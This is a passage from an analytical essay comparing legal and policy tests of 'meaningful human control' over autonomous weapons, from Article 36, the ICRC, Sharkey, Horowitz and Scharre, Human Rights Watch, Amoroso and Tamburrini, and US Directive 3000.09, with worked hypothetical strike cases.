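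Roff and Moyes's version is looser on one point than the one Moyes wrote alone. They list timely human action but leave out the word "judgement", and they allow the timely intervention to come from "another system, process, or human", within anything from picoseconds to days. No human exercises judgement when a safety circuit aborts a launch in a picosecond. Taken alone, the element on timely action could be satisfied by an operator who presses a button on cue while a computer does all the checking. That operator would still fail the element about information, and Roff and Moyes intended the elements to work cumulatively.

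Neither version mentions the authority to refuse. An officer without that authority approves only nominally, even after reading the whole file. Moyes came closest in his legal argument, where he noted that a person needs some kind of control to act on a legal judgement. That implies a right to refuse, but an army designing a procedure from the four elements could easily overlook it.

### Why the attack is the unit

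An approval that covers too much may be only nominal, even if the operator has good information, plenty of time and a working stop button. Article 36 therefore asked from the beginning for control over individual attacks rather than over weapons or operations. It accepted in 2013 that one attack may include several target objects. But it argued that control would stop being meaningful once a weapon carried out several attacks that each required fresh consideration of the target, the context and the effects.

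An attack, in Article 49 of the First Additional Protocol, is an act of violence against the adversary, in offence or defence. Article 36 built its legal argument on the rules that apply to each one:

1. Article 57 places its duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and these are people. A machine can carry out a process that resembles a legal rule, but the law does not address machines.
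2. Under Article 51, an attack must aim at a specific military objective, or it is indiscriminate.
3. Under Article 52, an object is a military objective only if attacking it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.
4. Under Articles 51 and 57, the people responsible must judge whether the attack is proportionate, and must cancel or suspend it if it proves unlawful.
5. So a person must judge each attack on a specific objective at a particular time, and must be able to act on that judgement. A machine may not go on from one attack to the next without a new human judgement.

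This argument is attractive because it doesn't depend on machines being bad at anything. If it is sound, a person would still need to judge each attack, even by a weapon that recognised tanks perfectly.

Jensen denies that the text supports Moyes's argument. He argues that Article 57 requires an analysis but does not require a human to perform it, and that the parties to the CCW have never agreed that the law demands human involvement in selecting and engaging targets. He is right on both points, but his reading of "those who plan or decide" damages Moyes's case less than he supposes. He takes the phrase to cover every level of command, including whoever orders an autonomous weapon into battle, so he too leaves people with the duty. The two disagree about whether a commander can discharge that duty by launching a machine that will do the analysis later. Moyes thought that programming the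 judgement in advance would abandon the rules' case-by-case approach. The Protocol's drafters did not have such machines in mind, and its text alone can't settle the question.

The duty to cancel an attack is harder for Moyes's argument. Jensen points out that nobody can recall a shell after firing it, and the law has never forbidden artillery for that reason. So the law can't generally require that a human be able to stop an attack until the moment of impact. But a shell is in the air only briefly, and little is likely to change below it in that time. Circumstances have much more time to change while a weapon searches for hours, so the reason for accepting that a shell can't be recalled doesn't apply to such a weapon.

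The ICRC supports Moyes's conclusion with a stricter argument. It treats each instance in which an autonomous weapon selects and engages a specific person or object as a separate attack, which begins when a human activates the weapon. It reasons that humans must make the legal assessment and have no further opportunity to do so after activation. It acknowledges that others define the beginning and end of an attack differently.

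### How an attack could widen

Those differences explain what Article 36 feared. Moyes warned that autonomy might expand the concept of an attack from the tactical level of war, where units fight particular engagements, to the operational and strategic levels, where commanders plan campaigns. If a weapon can search for and strike targets across a district all day, its owner will be tempted to call all the day's strikes one attack, and one approval will then satisfy a rule that requires approval of every attack. A commander could find the operation lawful based on its overall expected results, even though it included individual strikes that would be unlawful if judged separately.

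Roff and Moyes argued that a promise to comply with existing law isn't enough, because it depends on terms such as "attack", whose boundaries new technology can shift. Governments carry out national reviews of weapons before fielding them, and Moyes added that passing such a review means less if the weapon weakens the test reviewers use to judge it.

Article 36's warning was a prediction, which it supported by explaining how the problem could arise, not by citing a case. Two facts make it more than speculation. First, weapons that could tempt an army in this way already exist. Jensen cites the Harpy NG, an Israeli munition that can circle for up to nine hours over an area that a human has designated, looking for enemy radars. Second, several states, including Britain, France, Germany and the United States, already hold that the military advantage of an attack should be assessed over the attack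 "as a whole" and not part by part. The ICRC accepts this for strikes that belong together, such as strikes on separate radars in a single assault on an air-defence system, but insists that an attack as a whole must be a finite event with defined limits. A government that wanted to stretch the term "attack" would be extending an existing legal position.

### One truck, or six hours over 100 square kilometres

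Two hypothetical cases show how this stretching would affect an approval. In the first, an officer approves a missile strike on a truck carrying a rocket launcher while watching it on live video. The video shows everything within 200 metres, and the missile will arrive 30 seconds after launch. In the second, the same officer approves a six-hour search of 100 square kilometres by a weapon that will strike up to twelve vehicles matching the launcher's target profile. The officer is equally conscientious in both cases and spends an hour on each decision.

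| What the officer has to judge | One observed truck | Six-hour search |
|---|---|---|
| Is the object military? | The launcher is visible | It depends on what else matches the profile |
| Who is nearby? | The video shows an empty field and one house | Unknown, for up to twelve places |
| What would the strike achieve? | The loss of this launcher today | It depends on the earlier strikes and on the battle |
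| Can anyone call it off? | Yes, until launch | Only if someone is watching and the link holds |

The area is nearly 800 times as large as the one in the video, and the delay before the last possible strike is 720 times as long. By the fifth hour, a road that was empty at dawn may be full of people leaving a village. The enemy may have withdrawn, so that destroying a ninth launcher no longer justifies any risk to the people around it. The officer has approved that ninth strike without knowing where or when it will happen. With a second hour of study, the officer would know more about the weapon and the district, but still not which vehicle the weapon will strike ninth.

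Suppose also that each engagement has a 3% chance of hitting a vehicle that is not a launcher, independently of the others. The chance of at least one such mistake in twelve engagements is 1 − 0.97¹², or about 31%. The risk would be the same if someone approved each engagement separately but merely pressed the button. But if an officer looked at each proposed target and rejected two thirds of the wrong ones and none of the right ones, the chance of a mistaken strike would fall to 1% per proposal and about 11% over twelve. Separate approvals therefore protect people only if the officer actually assesses each target, which is why Article 36 needed to ask for control that was meaningful as well as control over individual attacks.

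The search could be acceptable in some circumstances. In 2015, Article 36 said that a user has less control when a weapon operates for longer, over a wider area, with a broader target profile, or in a place with more objects that fit the profile. If the 100 square kilometres were open sea closed to civilian shipping, and the profile were that of a warship, the officer might be able to answer every question in the table before launch. If the weapon instead searched farmland for the same six hours, with a profile that also fits a lorry carrying pipes, most of those questions would remain unanswered.

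### Commanders already approve large operations

Soldiers may reasonably object that broad approval is nothing new. A general who approves an offensive does not know which house a platoon will fire on in the second week, yet nobody calls that approval empty.

The general's judgement isn't empty, because officers and soldiers who can see the house, and who have legal duties of their own, make further judgements before anyone fires at it. Roff and Moyes therefore placed the requirement for meaningful control at the tactical level, the lowest at which anyone must make a legal judgement, and denied that orders from higher up could show control over what happens there. The drafting history that Jensen cites lends them some support. Some delegations worried that the words "plan or decide" would burden junior officers, but a very large majority wanted one provision to cover every situation, including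 close combat, where low-ranking officers may decide the fate of civilians. In an autonomous search, the officer who launches the weapon is in the general's position but has no platoon to make the later judgements.

This reply works less well against older weapons. After an artillery officer fires a sensor-fused shell, no one below the officer makes a further judgement either. Article 36 could answer only that the shell operates over a small enough area, and for a short enough time, that the officer can foresee the possible results. That is a difference of degree, so Article 36 would still need to specify how large an area and how long a time are too much.

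### How large an attack may be

Article 36 raised the question of limits on area, duration and number of targets several times but gave no figures. In March 2015 it prepared a note, *Roundtable meeting ahead of the CCW meeting on 'lethal autonomous weapons systems'*, for British members of parliament who were about to meet the country's CCW delegation. The government had told parliament the previous November that a human assessed every target and authorised every release of weapons in British operations. Article 36 replied in the note that control must be more than "a person pressing a button when instructed by a computer". It then asked whether a released weapon could choose which military vehicles to hit from a group that a commander had set as the objective, or could find an objective of its own.

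Moyes returned to the example of the group of vehicles a year later. Striking them one by one might be reasonable if they stood in a bounded area that the commander knew about. He asked at what point the legal assessment would become unreasonable if the vehicles were spread over an ever larger area that the commander knew less about. Article 36 conceded that neither the law nor the four elements settled this. Roff and Moyes likewise called it an open question how close together the targets of one attack must be and how long that attack may last.

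The definition that Moyes recommended to the CCW has the same uncertainty. It describes lethal autonomous weapons as weapons with elements of autonomy that operate "without the necessary forms of human control". A ban using this definition would prohibit nothing in particular until states agreed which forms were necessary. Article 36 defended the open wording as a way to structure negotiations that had hardly begun, and a phrase with numbers in it would probably have attracted fewer governments. But a defence ministry could accept all four elements and still call the six-hour search a single attack. Article 36 could reply that the search strained the purpose of the rules, though it could not name a limit that the search broke.

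The ICRC's approach avoids part of this difficulty because the size of the attack matters much less under it. Whoever activates the weapon must ensure that every possible strike will be lawful, throughout the area and for as long as the weapon is active. Calling the search one attack would gain the army very little, as the officer would still be responsible for the ninth vehicle. This rule is much tighter than the one Article 36 had spelled out. The ICRC concludes that users can assess the lawfulness of every possible strike only under strict constraints, and it wants a treaty to limit autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars, in situations where no civilians are present.

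## Other tests of real control from advocates and scholars

Article 36 left governments to work out how much information and time an operator needs. Campaigners, policy analysts and scholars offered their own answers between 2014 and 2021. An operator who presses a button whenever a light comes on fails all of their tests, but the tests give different results for operators in more realistic positions.

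### Five levels of supervision

Sharkey and Brehm (2014), in *Losing control of our humanity*, adapted a scale of five levels from engineering research on how people supervise machines. Sharkey (2018), in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, later explained the scale to the GGE and gave a verdict on each level:

| Level | The program | The human | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does not choose targets | Deliberates about a target, then starts the attack | Ideal |
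| 2 | Lists possible targets | Chooses which to attack | Acceptable if the human really deliberates |
| 3 | Selects a target | Must approve before the attack | Unacceptable |
| 4 | Selects a target and attacks unless stopped | Has a limited time to veto | Unacceptable |
| 5 | Selects a target and attacks | Takes no part | Unacceptable |

Sharkey rejects Level 3, which is what most people mean by a human in the loop, as well as full autonomy.

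His reason comes from psychology. People reason quickly and automatically when they ride a bicycle, and slowly and deliberately when they weigh a diplomatic decision. Deliberation takes attention and memory, so stress or hurry easily disrupts it. When people reason automatically, they suppress doubt, make up a story to connect the fragments they have, and ignore missing evidence. Someone watching people load muckrakes onto a truck may think they are loading rifles. A man firing a rifle looks hostile to an observer who hasn't noticed the wolf hunting his goats. People reasoning automatically also tend to accept suggestions, and at level 3 the program gives them only one. Sharkey cites an experiment by M. L. Cummings with an interface for supervising Tomahawk missiles in flight. Operators working at level 3 were significantly less accurate when the computer's recommendation was wrong.

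He also objects to the veto because IHL requires attackers to presume that a person is a civilian if there is doubt, whereas a weapon at level 4 attacks unless somebody objects. Suppose that software proposes 100 targets and the operator can't decide about 20 of them in the time allowed. A weapon that needs approval would leave those 20 alone, while one that attacks unless vetoed would strike all 20, including any that are wrong. The operator understands the targets equally well in both cases, but only the approval requirement protects people when the operator is in doubt.

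This is a good argument for preferring level 3 to level 4, but it does not explain why level 3 is unacceptable. The Tomahawk experiment is evidence that operators who approve a single recommendation miss errors, which falls well short of showing that nobody can approve one properly. Sharkey also lists five conditions that he considers necessary for meaningful control. The operator must:

1. have full awareness of the target area when starting a specific attack;
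2. be able to notice and respond to changes since the attack was planned;
3. take an active mental part in the attack;
4. have time to deliberate about the target, the need for the attack and its likely effects;
5. have a means of suspending or aborting the attack quickly.

An operator who spent an hour checking one proposed target against live video and independent intelligence might meet all five conditions but would still be at level 3. An army could also move from level 3 to level 2 by adding a second suggested target to the screen. Sharkey recognizes part of this problem when he warns that people shown a ranked list tend to accept the target at the top. The five conditions are therefore the better test of an individual approval, and the levels help show where operators are likely to fail it.

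### Lessons from weapons already in use

ICRAC, which Sharkey chaired, had put much the same conditions to the CCW in May 2014. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, replied that hardly any weapon had ever met them. Michael Horowitz is a political scientist who later worked on the West Point experiment, and Paul Scharre was then at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They pointed out that soldiers have fired at places they could not fully observe since at least the invention of the catapult, and that a thrown rock can't be called back. If such control has almost never existed in war, autonomous weapons are not new in lacking it.

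They worked in the opposite direction, from weapons that armies use without controversy to the features that these have in common. A fighter pilot shooting at an aircraft beyond visual range may have only seconds to decide, knows only what sensors and computers report, and relies on another computer to guide the missile. At least 30 countries have defences that fire at incoming missiles or rockets by themselves while a person supervises and can switch them off. Horowitz and Scharre thought that humans controlled all of these weapons, and they identified three components of that control:

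1. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
2. They know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they are doing is lawful.
3. Engineers have designed and tested the weapon for effective control, and operators have the training to use it.

The button-presser fails the first two components. The third excludes another kind of empty approval, in which the operator thinks carefully about what the weapon should do but has no good idea what it will do. For this component, Horowitz and Scharre drew on the 2012 US directive, which calls for tests in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt, a readable interface, and clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

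The three components do not require a minimum time, a way to abort after launch, or a separate approval for each target. They also do not require everyone involved to know everything about the attack. An operator, like Ekelhof's F-16 pilot, may rely on the people who chose the target, who remain responsible for that choice. Horowitz and Scharre add, however, that relying on others "does not mean blind trust". They leave open whether meaningful control should apply to the rules of engagement, the individual attack or the design of the weapon. This is a large gap, because a commander who sets the rules of engagement makes an informed and conscious decision without knowing about any particular target.

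A test based on existing practice is realistic, but it assumes that this practice is satisfactory. Horowitz and Scharre wrote that supervised defences had operated for decades without raising significant questions about whether they were legal or appropriate. Yet their own example of an accountability gap, in which a weapon hits the wrong target and nobody is responsible, is the US Patriot air-defence system, which shot down two allied aircraft in 2003. Roff and Moyes left open how far current practice should set the standard, since human control over existing weapons already has limits.

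### Control as a legal duty

Campaigners looked for a standard in existing law instead. The fullest attempt is *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), a memorandum for CCW delegates by Human Rights Watch and Harvard's International Human Rights Clinic (IHRC). The two groups wanted humans to control the selection and engagement of targets in individual attacks as well as the overall operation. Under this standard, a commander could not authorise an operation and leave the choice of targets to the machine. The groups also expected a human to be able to prevent an unlawful attack and to intervene if a weapon malfunctioned or was hacked.

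Their moral argument is that deciding to kill takes "prudential judgment", the ability to apply broad principles and past experience to a particular situation, and that empathy can restrain the person making the decision. Their legal argument rests on precedents. A 1907 convention on sea mines required unanchored contact mines to become harmless within an hour after the people who laid them lost control of them. The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty prohibits anti-personnel mines that the victim sets off but permits those that a soldier detonates by remote control.

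Human Rights Watch and IHRC reasoned from International Court of Justice precedent that control over weapons should apply to each attack. In 1986 the court found that the United States, though deeply involved with the contra rebels in Nicaragua, was not responsible for their violations because it lacked "effective control" of the operations in which they committed them. In 2007 the court confirmed that a state must control the specific operation to be responsible, and that influence over a group's overall actions is not enough.

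These precedents show that control is a familiar legal idea, but they are less help against nominal approval. The mine treaty permits mines that an operator detonates and bans those that the victim sets off, so it would permit a mine operated by a soldier with orders to detonate it whenever a light came on. Courts use "effective control" to decide who is liable, so a commander with less control is less likely to be punished. To address this, Human Rights Watch and IHRC proposed making control an obligation, as in environmental law, where states must control pollution. A commander could then be guilty of using a weapon without meaningful control even if it harmed nobody.

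Human Rights Watch and IHRC also used command responsibility, the doctrine that punishes commanders for failing to prevent or punish crimes by their subordinates, as a model of what control involves. Alessandra Spadaro, who teaches international law, objects that this doctrine requires a subordinate who has committed a crime and can be punished for it, and that controlling a person is different from controlling a weapon. The two groups had largely conceded the point about liability, since they expected most commanders to escape command responsibility for what a robot did. Spadaro still thinks the doctrine can help define a supervisor's duty to prevent war crimes.

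The memorandum provides no way to recognise control when it is present. It sets no minimum time and does not list what the operator must know. Its central requirement is that human perception and judgement inform the decision to use lethal force in the specific instance, which an army could claim about almost any approval.

### Filling the empty box

In August 2018 the GGE agreed that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use lethal force. A year later, the international lawyer Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher of science and technology Guglielmo Tamburrini argued that the agreement went no further. Even governments that supported meaningful human control had not settled what made it meaningful, they argued, so the requirement was "little more than an empty box". They proposed to define it by giving the human a role in answer to each of the main objections to autonomous weapons.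 In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021), they named these roles fail-safe actor, accountability attractor and moral agency enactor, and insisted that human control must fulfil all three in every case.

The human role of fail-safe actor addresses the objection that machines will break the laws of war. Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that machines make different mistakes from soldiers, not necessarily more. In adversarial tests, where researchers try to fool a system, image classifiers mistook school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles. A weapon could therefore outperform soldiers on average and still make a disastrous error that any person would have noticed.

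The operator can catch such an error only if they can see some of the basis for the machine's conclusion. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, therefore required the system to present its information in terms a person can understand and to explain why it proposes a target. They considered weapons that could not do this incompatible with meaningful control, and acknowledged that deep neural networks mostly could not do it in 2019. They suggested special rules for defences that must react in a split second, with display colours showing how closely an incoming object resembles a known projectile.

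The accountability attractor addresses the worry that nobody will be punishable for a war crime. Criminal courts generally need proof of intent or knowledge, and a commander whose weapon made a bizarre error of perception could plausibly say that nobody could have foreseen it. Amoroso and Tamburrini use Johannes Himmelreich's definition of control, under which a commander controls an outcome if some order would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations and the outcome would not occur in those situations without that order.

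Under this definition, the operator with the light and the button controls whether the weapon fires, because it fires when they press the button and not otherwise. But they do not control whether it hits a lawful target, because the light could come on for a school bus in a situation that looks the same to them. Commanders have the same problem on a larger scale. To claim control, they must be confident that the battlefield resembles the one they had in mind, and that confidence falls if the place is crowded or the weapon searches for hours. Amoroso and Tamburrini deny that states could solve the problem by paying for all civilian damage regardless of fault, because compensation does not serve the purpose of punishing a crime.

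The human role of "moral agency enactor" is meant to meet the objection that autonomous weapons violate human dignity. The philosopher Susanne Burri compared an autonomous weapon to a lion, which shows no disrespect to the prey it kills. Amoroso and Tamburrini reply that the comparison reduces a decision about someone's life to checking whether the target is legitimate, and they want a human intention behind that decision. Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven had proposed two broader conditions in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). "Tracking" requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and facts, and "tracing" requires a link from each outcome back to at least one human who helped to design or operate the system.

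Although the roles never change, the degree of control that they require does. Amoroso and Tamburrini criticise both the Dutch government's view that control at the planning stage is enough and proposals to forbid all autonomy in weapons. The first leaves a weapon unsupervised after launch, when civilians may appear, and the second would prohibit defences such as Iron Dome. They want states to agree on rules of the form "if the weapon has these properties, then it needs this level of control". The relevant properties are:

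- the mission, including whether it is offensive or defensive and whether the targets are people or objects;
- the place, and especially whether civilians are present;
- the way the weapon works, since loitering, learning and swarming make it harder to predict.

They took the levels from Sharkey with small changes. At their level 4, the human can override the weapon, but the definition doesn't include a time limit. Levels 1 and 2 are the default for every weapon, and any level with less human control needs an exception that states have agreed on. They would allow level 3 against people in deserts or on the high seas if no civilians are there, with human approval so that someone can check whether anyone is wounded or surrendering. They rule out level 5. They count a salvo of missiles that divide up a particular line of enemy tanks as level 1, although it may look like level 5, because a human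 has already identified the tanks.

The most useful part of Amoroso and Tamburrini's proposal is its default, which would require a human to choose the targets of any weapon that states had not considered, until they agreed otherwise. Amoroso and Tamburrini note that the ICRC's 2021 proposal, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest, has no such default. The weak point of their own proposal is the connection between the roles and the levels. A level specifies who acts and in what order, but an operator at level 2 could pick from a list in five seconds without performing any of the three roles. They rely on training and design to prevent this, but do not say how well an operator must catch errors to count as a fail-safe.

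### A ten-second veto over a town

An invented case shows what these tests have in common. An armed drone is circling a town when its software classifies a van as a mortar carrier. The operator's screen shows a still picture of the van, the classification and a ten-second countdown, after which the drone will fire unless the operator presses a stop button. The button works, and the operator's orders allow them to use it. The van is parked outside a bakery, and nobody on the operator's side has seen it before.

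All four tests exclude this arrangement. Sharkey would class it as level 4. Amoroso and Tamburrini would require level 1 or 2 for an offensive weapon loitering among civilians. Human Rights Watch and IHRC want human judgement to inform the particular strike, and ten seconds with a still picture allows almost no time for it. Horowitz and Scharre accept that a pilot may decide in seconds, so the countdown alone would not fail their test. The arrangement fails it because neither the operator nor the commander who launched the drone knows enough about the van and the bakery to ensure that the strike is lawful. The arrangement would also fail Article 36's requirement of a positive action to start the attack.

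These verdicts rest on a shared view that real control requires someone to have information about the strike, time to use it, and the power to refuse, but the drone's operator has only the last of these.

The authors agree less closely than they seem to. Horowitz and Scharre do not list time separately, although a decision can hardly be informed if nobody had time to take in the information. They are satisfied if a human can refuse before launch, while Sharkey also wants a way to stop the attack afterwards. The authors disagree openly when the facts are changed.

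| Case | Sharkey | Horowitz and Scharre | Human Rights Watch and IHRC | Amoroso and Tamburrini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-second veto over the van | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| An hour, live video and a full file, then approval of the strike on the van | Fails as level 3, but may meet the five conditions | Passes | Probably passes | Fails |
| Ten-second veto over a gun shooting down rockets aimed at the town | Fails as level 4 | Passes | Not discussed | Passes if states agree to the exception |

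The middle row is the strangest, because Sharkey's levels and Amoroso and Tamburrini's default both exclude a careful approval of the van, yet could allow the same operator to pick the van from a list of three drawn up by the same software. The best defence of this result is that an outside inspector can find out whether a program proposed one target or several, but can rarely find out what an operator understood at the time. A rule about the number of targets proposed is therefore easier to enforce, and it guards against automation bias in the ordinary operator. However, it forbids some good approvals and permits some bad choices. Horowitz and Scharre's test would sort these cases more accurately, but only for someone who knew what the operator knew, and the army usually controls that evidence.

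The rockets raise the question of whether a veto can ever be enough. Hesitating over them could kill the people the gun is protecting, as with C-RAM in Iraq, whereas hesitating over the van may save the people in the bakery. Sharkey and Brehm observed that such defences leave operators little meaningful control beyond switching them on and off, and that armies had so far used them in uncluttered places without civilians. Sharkey's guidelines still make no exception for them. The strongest reason for varying the standard is that a defence few people want to ban would be unacceptable under a single scale for all weapons.

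A variable standard, however, lets armies dispute how much control a weapon needs. Suppose a robot at an army barracks in the same town shoots at people who approach the gate unless a guard vetoes the shot within ten seconds. The army could present it to Horowitz and Scharre as a supervised defence, and they would have to ask what the guard and the commander knew. Under Amoroso and Tamburrini's 2019 wording, which allowed a veto for weapons with "exclusively defensive functions", the army might have claimed the exception. In 2021 Amoroso and Tamburrini limited the exception to defences against objects, so the guard would have to choose whether to shoot.

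## What "meaningful", "appropriate" and "sufficient" each require

The US Defense Department calls for "appropriate" human judgement over the use of force, while Article 36 calls for "meaningful" human control over individual attacks. The department's wording might allow the guard's ten-second veto at the barracks gate, but Article 36's would probably forbid it.

### Early reactions to the phrase

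According to UNIDIR, many states at the first CCW expert meeting in May 2014 welcomed meaningful human control as a basis for discussion, while others said it needed more work. UNIDIR found the phrase more precise than terms such as "in the loop", and considered "judgment" a more passive word than "control".

UNIDIR also noticed that people were already leaving out what "meaningful human control" was supposed to be over. Different speakers meant weapon systems, their critical functions or individual attacks. The choice matters for nominal approval because an operator with a working off switch has some control over the weapon system, even if they approve every strike by reflex. People also disagreed about "control". Some took it to mean that a person makes every critical decision, while others thought that a reliable and predictable design could provide enough control with nobody in the loop.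 UNIDIR did not think the phrase necessarily needed a precise definition, since the laws of war already forbid "unnecessary suffering" and "indiscriminate effects" without defining either.

In May 2014 the ICRC called for "human control" of a weapon's "critical functions", meaning acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking targets, without an adjective such as "meaningful". This wording specifies what people must control but not how well, so the operator who presses a button whenever a light comes on might meet the requirement. By 2025 the ICRC was writing of "context-specific human assessments", which that operator clearly does not make.

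### Why Article 36 preferred "meaningful"

In 2016 Article 36 answered critics who called its adjective vague. It suspected that some diplomats disliked the phrase partly because no state had come up with it. It granted that negotiators could say "appropriate", "effective", "sufficient" or "necessary" instead, and that every one of these words, like its own, would stay vague until states spelled out the elements of control behind it. It still gave four reasons for preferring "meaningful":

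- The word is broad.
- It is general, whereas "appropriate" depends on the context.
- It derives from an overarching principle, whereas "effective" and "sufficient" depend on outcomes.
- It suggests human meaning, as opposed to something administrative, technical or bureaucratic.

Breadth was useful in 2016, when nobody had agreed on what control consisted of, but it would be a drawback in a finished treaty. The reason about human meaning bears most directly on nominal approval, because reflexively pressing a button is exactly the kind of administrative act Article 36 wanted to exclude. It is also the hardest reason to turn into a rule, because a log can record that someone pressed a button but not what they understood at the time.

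Context matters for "meaningful" control as well as "appropriate" control. Article 36 held that a user has less control over a weapon that searches a wider area for longer. But on its view, the standard for meaningful control is fixed, and a more difficult context makes it harder to meet. With "appropriate", the standard itself can change with the context, and the army that wants to use the weapon will usually describe that context.

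Article 36 did not specifically object to "necessary", which it used in its own proposed definition of the weapons. It objected to "sufficient" as the name of the overall goal, but wrote that each element of control would eventually need its own tests of "sufficiency", such as how much a commander must know about the target area. It warned delegates not to let the choice of adjective delay work on those tests.

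### The Pentagon's formula

The American wording comes from Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. The 2012 version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2012), required designers to build weapons that allow the people using them "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Its 2023 replacement, which has the same title (Department of Defense, 2023), kept that wording. Garamone (2023), in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, an article on a Pentagon website, described the core of the policy as unchanged. Human Rights Watch (2023), which considers the policy inadequate, agreed that the revision was not radical.

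According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the January 2023 version was still the latest in March 2026, and the defence secretary must tell Congress's defence committees about any change within 30 days. That summer, the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) treated it as the policy in force and noted that "appropriate levels of human judgment" had never been clearly defined.

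The important word in the formula may be "allow". A weapon with a clear display, a generous time limit and a working stop button allows its operator to exercise judgement, so the design complies even if the operator approves a strike without looking. Other parts of the Department of Defense policy address the causes of nominal approval. They require that operators be trained, that the interface be "readily understandable" to them, and that whoever authorises or operates the weapon act with "appropriate care" and within the laws of war. None of these requirements sets a minimum amount of judgement for a particular strike.

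The judgement also does not have to concern a particular strike. The Congressional Research Service wrote *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) after the AI company Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models in fully autonomous weapons. The paper explains that a human must assess the environment and decide to deploy the weapon, "which can then operate autonomously". In 2018 the United States told the GGE that the wording reflected "a deliberate decision" to permit weapons whose programming makes targeting decisions.

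The policy also creates an incentive to add an operator whose approval is nominal. Three senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must review them again before the armed forces field them. They check, among other things, that the weapon allows appropriate human judgement. A semi-autonomous weapon, which engages only targets that an operator has selected, needs no such review. Its software may find and point out possible targets, provided that "operator control is retained" over the decision to select them. The 2012 text said "human control" instead of "operator control".

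Suppose a manufacturer takes an autonomous weapon that would need this senior review and adds a light and a button, so that it can't fire until somebody presses the button. If pressing it counts as selecting the target, the weapon becomes semi-autonomous and skips the review. The general rule about appropriate judgement would still apply, but only through the ordinary process for buying weapons. American diplomats have argued that an operator can have control without judgement, yet the definition that decides whether a weapon skips the review refers to control.

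Congress may make the requirement stricter. The Arms Control Association reported that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill on 10 June 2026 that would require the department to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment". The department would then have to make sure people exercise judgement, not just build weapons that allow it. The draft would also require a means of stopping the weapon and records of the data and logic behind target selection. Those records would help an investigator determine whether an operator had any basis for a decision. But the committee kept the word "appropriate", and the draft's requirements don't define how much judgement is enough.

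### The American case against "control"

The United States argued in 2018 that force should carry out the intentions of commanders and operators, and that control is the wrong thing to focus on. Its example was a US Air Force system that takes over an aircraft when it is about to hit the ground and hands it back once the danger has passed. The pilot briefly has no control, but the result is what the pilot would want. In the US view, the danger to guard against is the "unintended engagement", such as a strike on civilians or friendly troops, or on an authorised target after the two sides have agreed a ceasefire.

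On this view, autonomy often helps a weapon carry out its user's intention. A Javelin missile steers itself to a target that a soldier has identified, so it does this better than an unguided rocket. A commander could also confine an autonomous weapon to an enemy headquarters complex that is itself a military objective. Nobody would approve each shot, but the United States compared this to shelling the complex with artillery, which commanders have long done lawfully. It added that control systems differ so much between weapons that lessons about one may be of little use for another, and that existing treaties regulate the effects of weapons without trying to increase human control as such. CNA (2018), an American research centre, reached a similar view based on recent US operations and urged the CCW to discuss outcomes instead of processes such as human control.

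The best evidence for the American preference for "judgement" over "control" is the operator who only presses a button. This operator decides when the weapon fires, which is a good deal of control in the ordinary sense, but exercises no judgement. A rule requiring human judgement over each strike would exclude this operator, while one requiring only human control might not. Anyone who wants to exclude nominal approval therefore has a reason to prefer the American term.

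However, much of the American paper argues against manual control, which Article 36 had never demanded. The United States cited the SMArt 155 shell to show that autonomy can increase control over force, but Article 36 had not called that shell uncontrolled. Requiring only "judgment" is also insufficient, because a person can judge well and be unable to act. For example, an officer may read the whole file and conclude that a strike is unlawful, but have no right to refuse. A rule against nominal approval needs to require both judgement and control, and the Geneva negotiators' 2025 draft at least mentions both in the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

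Intention is a doubtful substitute for either. In 2014, UNIDIR asked whose intention would count: the designer's, the programmer's, the manufacturer's, the commander's or the operator's. If programming alone can express a human intention, a weapon can carry out that intention without anyone having thought about the person it kills. The United States partly answers this by saying that the commander must still make the legal judgements that IHL requires. That sets a minimum, but a weaker one if an army can treat six hours of strikes as a single attack.

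Ray Acheson, a disarmament campaigner at the talks, objected in *Effectuating our intention* (2018) that the Americans assumed their weapons would do what commanders wanted because of engineering, testing and training. That assumption is a serious problem for software that has to recognise people in an unfamiliar town, and a smaller one for a missile that homes in on radar signals. Acheson also rejected the American complaint that "meaningful human control" was divisive, since most states had come to support the term. But states can support the same term and mean different things by it. The Americans had made this complaint too, and it applies at least as well to "appropriate".

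### The button-presser under each wording

The three adjectives treat the button-presser differently, depending on what the weapon is for and how good its software is.

| Wording | Very accurate software choosing targets in a town | Missile defence |
|---|---|---|
| "Meaningful" control | Excludes the operator | Needs real control in the way people set up the weapon |
| "Appropriate" judgement | Depends on how much the army thinks appropriate | Accepts the operator, or no approval at all |
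| "Sufficient" control | Accepts the operator if the aim is accuracy | Accepts the operator if the aim is to stop missiles |

"Sufficient" has no clear meaning until someone specifies what the control must be sufficient for. Suppose an army wants no more than 1% of approved targets to be wrong. Its software proposes 1,000 targets, 5 of them wrong, and an operator approves them all without checking. The error rate is 0.5%, so the army has met its aim. Now suppose a careful reviewer works with poorer software that gets 100 of 1,000 targets wrong. The reviewer catches 70 of these and mistakenly rejects 45 of the 900 right ones. Of the 885 approved targets, 30 are wrong, which is 3.4% and above the army's limit.

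By this test, control is sufficient with an operator who contributed nothing and insufficient with one who removed most of the errors. That is defensible if the only aim is to avoid misidentifying targets, because fewer people die by mistake under the first arrangement. But an attack on a correctly identified target can still be disproportionate. If the aim is for a human to judge the lawfulness of each attack, an operator who only presses the button does not have sufficient control, however accurate the system is.

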